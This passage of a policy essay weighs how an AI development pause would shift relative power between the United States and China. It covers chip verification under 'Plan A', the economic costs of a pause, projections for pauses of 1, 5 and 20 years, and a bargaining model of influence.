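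Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the countries could do this without trusting each other. They would trace existing chips through sales records and other evidence, and move them to data centres that both countries' auditors could inspect. Other auditors would work in the chip factories and follow each new chip to an approved site. Both countries would raise the permitted capability level at the same time and rate.

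The plan estimates that this would find 98.5 per cent of chips. The 1.5 per cent it missed would be about 30,000 H100-equivalents at China's present level of compute. The plan calculates that a secret project of that relative size would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, which is one reason it opposes a much longer slowdown. Treaties also break down. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START agreements on nuclear arms lasted a few decades and the nuclear deal with Iran barely two years.

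If the agreement failed, either country could use built-in switches to destroy the data centres built since the agreement began. As a cruder safeguard, the United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so that each could easily seize the other's data centres.

Plan A would pause AI research but let the economy keep growing. It forecasts growth of about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33 and proposes that countries limit themselves to one doubling a year. If one economy grew by 150 per cent a year and another by 100 per cent, the first would become about nine times larger relative to the second in ten years. Forecasts based on ageing and ordinary investment would then be almost useless. The balance between countries would depend on how many chips and robots each started with and how strictly each kept to the limit.

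The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at only 5 to 20 per cent. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it.

### The objection to sharing research

Plan A would make frontier developers publish almost everything about how they train their models, but not the finished models. A researcher at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, supports this on the blog Planned Obsolescence but admits that the United States would give up "a huge chunk of its geopolitical lead". Most of the remaining lead is in compute, which the plan would also regulate and probably reduce.

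If American companies published their discoveries, their lead of about six months would soon disappear, and they could not easily rebuild it because everyone would see their next discovery too. This is a serious objection for a government that wants democracies to stay ahead.

One of the plan's three replies is that other countries should catch up. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that several companies in a single country are "a monopoly waiting to happen", because its government could nationalise them. He also sees a real chance that the United States would stop being a democracy if a few people there controlled superintelligence. This is a reason to care less about the American lead, but it does not show that democracies as a group would keep a lead. Someone who trusts American institutions more than Kokotajlo does will not find this argument convincing.

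*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* also argues that publication makes racing less attractive, because companies would have less commercial reason to look for new algorithms. It says this effect is intended. Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, had objected that forced disclosure would discourage innovation and that Plan A underestimated the horrors of authoritarianism. Slower discovery would leave fewer new algorithms for a secret project to use. But regulators would have to do most of the slowing, since a company can still profit from being first to apply a method that everybody knows.

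Their last reply is that full publication is not essential. Under an alternative they call filtered transparency, researchers would work inside secure sites, watched by auditors from both countries. Edited reports could leave the sites, and finished models could go to the data centres that serve customers. The researchers could also come and go, and the authors expect most leaks to happen that way. Their very rough guess is that about 47 per cent of new methods would still leak, compared with 67 per cent under full publication. China would therefore learn a good deal under any agreement that let it check American research closely. The United States could protect more of its lead by agreeing to a plain ban on large training runs, because inspectors can check compliance without learning how a company trains its models.

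### Early and late pauses

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that under many of his assumptions it is best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He considers only people alive today, most of whom will die of ageing or disease if technology does not change greatly. He compares building superintelligence, for them, to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

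A short, late pause would leave little time for economies and populations to change. It would also let researchers study the systems they are worried about, which answers Belrose's objection about weak models. Plan A accepts a version of this point and proposes pausing only at about the highest level of AI capability that humans can still control.

But a late pause puts the leader's advantage in models at greater risk, because the follower could automate more of its research and each month of lead might be worth more. Bostrom's reasoning also leaves out future generations. People who give them great weight would usually accept a longer delay for the same reduction in risk.

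If the United States and China kept installing chips during an early pause and then abandoned the agreement, the new race would be much quicker than the old one and would probably favour the United States. Kokotajlo estimates that ten times as much compute makes AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it ten times as fast. With seven times China's compute, the United States could do research about 2.6 times as fast as China, and with 25 times as much, about five times as fast.

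### The economic cost

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has so far raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent. The effect is small for such a large boom because most of the money is spent on imports. Extra spending from higher share prices brings the total to about 0.6 per cent, or roughly 200 billion dollars a year.

If a pause ended all this construction and nothing replaced it, American output would be 0.3 to 0.6 per cent lower. China gains that much on the United States in two to five months at the pace the IMF forecasts. The direct loss is therefore too small to determine whether a pause is worthwhile.

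A pause could do more economic damage if it caused a financial crash. Companies have started to borrow for data centres whose value depends on better models, and a sudden pause could leave them unable to repay. A pause that everyone expected to be short would do less damage than an open-ended one, because investors would still expect to use the buildings and chips.

In the first year or two, the United States would probably lose more than China. American private investment in AI was 23 times China's in 2025, and American households own far more shares than Chinese households do. China also depends less on the next frontier model. *Competing AI Strategies for the US and China*, from Brookings, describes a Chinese policy that aims to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, research and government services rather than to reach AGI. Chinese companies could continue most of that work with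 the models they already have.

America's allies would also suffer. A $100 billion cut in orders for chips and servers equals 0.3 per cent of American output but roughly a tenth of Taiwan's. China would lose some exports too, since it makes many of the circuit boards and simpler components in data centres.

Over 20 years, the largest loss would be the growth that better AI would have brought, and it is much less clear whether the United States or China would lose more. The United States would lose the benefit of being first, while China would lose automation that could make up for its shrinking workforce. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains so far "debatable and not large", so forecasters have little evidence to work with.

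### Pauses of 1, 5 and 20 years

The next table gives the direction and rough size of each change from the end of 2026. Except in the last row, it compares the United States with China. The chip figures assume that both countries keep making chips and that China cannot import American ones.

| Driver | 1 year | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gap, only the United States pauses | China draws roughly level | China leads by 1.5 to 2 years of progress | China far ahead |
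| Model gap, both pause | No change | No change if both comply | Secret research could close it |
| Chips (American lead now 7 to 1) | US, to over 10 to 1 | US, towards 25 to 1 | China, to 3 to 1 or less |
| Industry (electricity use) | China, +1.5% | China, +8% | China, about +35% |
| Growth (output at market exchange rates) | China, +1% | China, +8% | China, +11% to +50% |
| Population (working age) | US, +0.3% | US, +2% | US, +27% |
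| Regime change (democratic share of world output) | Either way, large change unlikely | Either way, up to 25 points if the US changes | Either way, large change quite likely |

Adding the rows together would count some effects twice, because the growth forecasts already include the decline in China's workforce and electricity is an input to both industry and AI. The 20-year figure for electricity assumes that growth continues at 4 per cent a year in China and 2.5 per cent in the United States. The 20-year figure for chips assumes that production eventually grows by 30 per cent a year and that China stays four years behind. If China caught up in chipmaking, the American lead could vanish.

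A one-year pause would have much effect only on models and chips, and that effect would depend on who pauses and what the pause covers. A five-year American pause would put China clearly ahead in models, but the United States might still have enough chips to overtake China after the pause. In a coordinated five-year pause, China's gain in output would be modest and the American lead in chips could grow. Over 20 years, the slow trends would produce large changes, but each trend would be very uncertain.

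The direction of regime change is not predictable. In the past 20 years V-Dem has reclassified India, Turkey, Mexico and Indonesia from democracies to autocracies, so another change in a large country during a long pause would not be surprising. The commenter who wanted to dismantle the chip industry thought the next hundred years might bring the world as much progress towards democracy and peace as Europe has made since 1926. The decline since 2000 does not support that hope over 20 years, though two decades are weak evidence about a century.

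### From capability to influence

People who fear these shifts assume that the stronger side will have more say over what happens when development resumes. In the extreme case where the first state to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, they are right, but only about strength in AI. The outcome would depend on who had the best models and enough chips to run them, and a country with a larger economy could have no influence at all. A pause's effect on population or output would then matter only if it changed which state built superintelligence first.

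If neither side could dominate, the two would have to bargain, and a simple model shows how much capability would be worth. Suppose that talks between the United States and China fail and both race, and that only a fraction *v* of the possible benefit survives, because racing is dangerous and wasteful. They would divide this remainder in proportion to capability. If they reach an agreement, each gets what it would have had without one, plus half of everything the agreement saves. America's share of influence is then

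I = ½ + v × (s − ½)

where s is its share of the two countries' combined capability. When racing would lose nothing, v is 1 and influence equals capability. When racing would ruin both, v is 0 and each has half the influence, however strong it is.

The United States now accounts for about 60 per cent of combined American and Chinese output at market exchange rates. After five years of forecast growth, its share would be about 58 per cent. If *v* is one half, its influence would fall from 55 to 54 per cent. If China gained on it by 1.6 per cent a year for 20 years, its influence would fall to 51 per cent. The United States has a larger share of the two countries' combined compute, 87.5 per cent, which would give it 69 per cent of the influence if influence depends on compute. Losing its whole lead in chips would then reduce its influence by 19 points.

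The model leaves out how capability can make a country more vulnerable. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, points out that China might gain if both countries destroyed their new data centres, because its economy could depend less on AI chips. The country with more compute would have more to lose from a breakdown and more reason to give way. China's hold on rare earths and the Netherlands' hold on EUV machines also give those countries influence that the model does not count.

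Relative strength also affects whether the two countries reach an agreement. Plan A expects China to want one because it is losing the AI race. The critique argues that China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else, and may not believe that a gap of about eight months in AI will be fatal. Kokotajlo answered that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, since the side that is falling behind usually does. A modest shift in relative strength towards China could therefore make China less willing to agree and the United States more willing.

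The rules of an agreement could matter more than any trend in the table. In Plan A, countries ban a training method when most of them, "weighted by bargaining clout", think it unsafe. The critique objects that this amounts to leaders threatening each other, with no procedure for settling disputes. Kokotajlo said he would welcome a better procedure, but that even this one would be better than the present situation.

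Democracies other than the United States would have little formal power under either proposal. MIRI's draft starts with a two-member executive council, made up of the United States and China, and Astral Codex Ten describes the remaining countries in Plan A as observers who do not really vote. Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan account for much of the democracies' combined research, industry and chipmaking, but this would give them influence over the council only if the United States consulted them or if they threatened to withhold what they make. Giving them seats would increase democracies' influence more than shortening a coordinated pause by a few years, but China would have strong reason to oppose a body in which democracies could outvote it.
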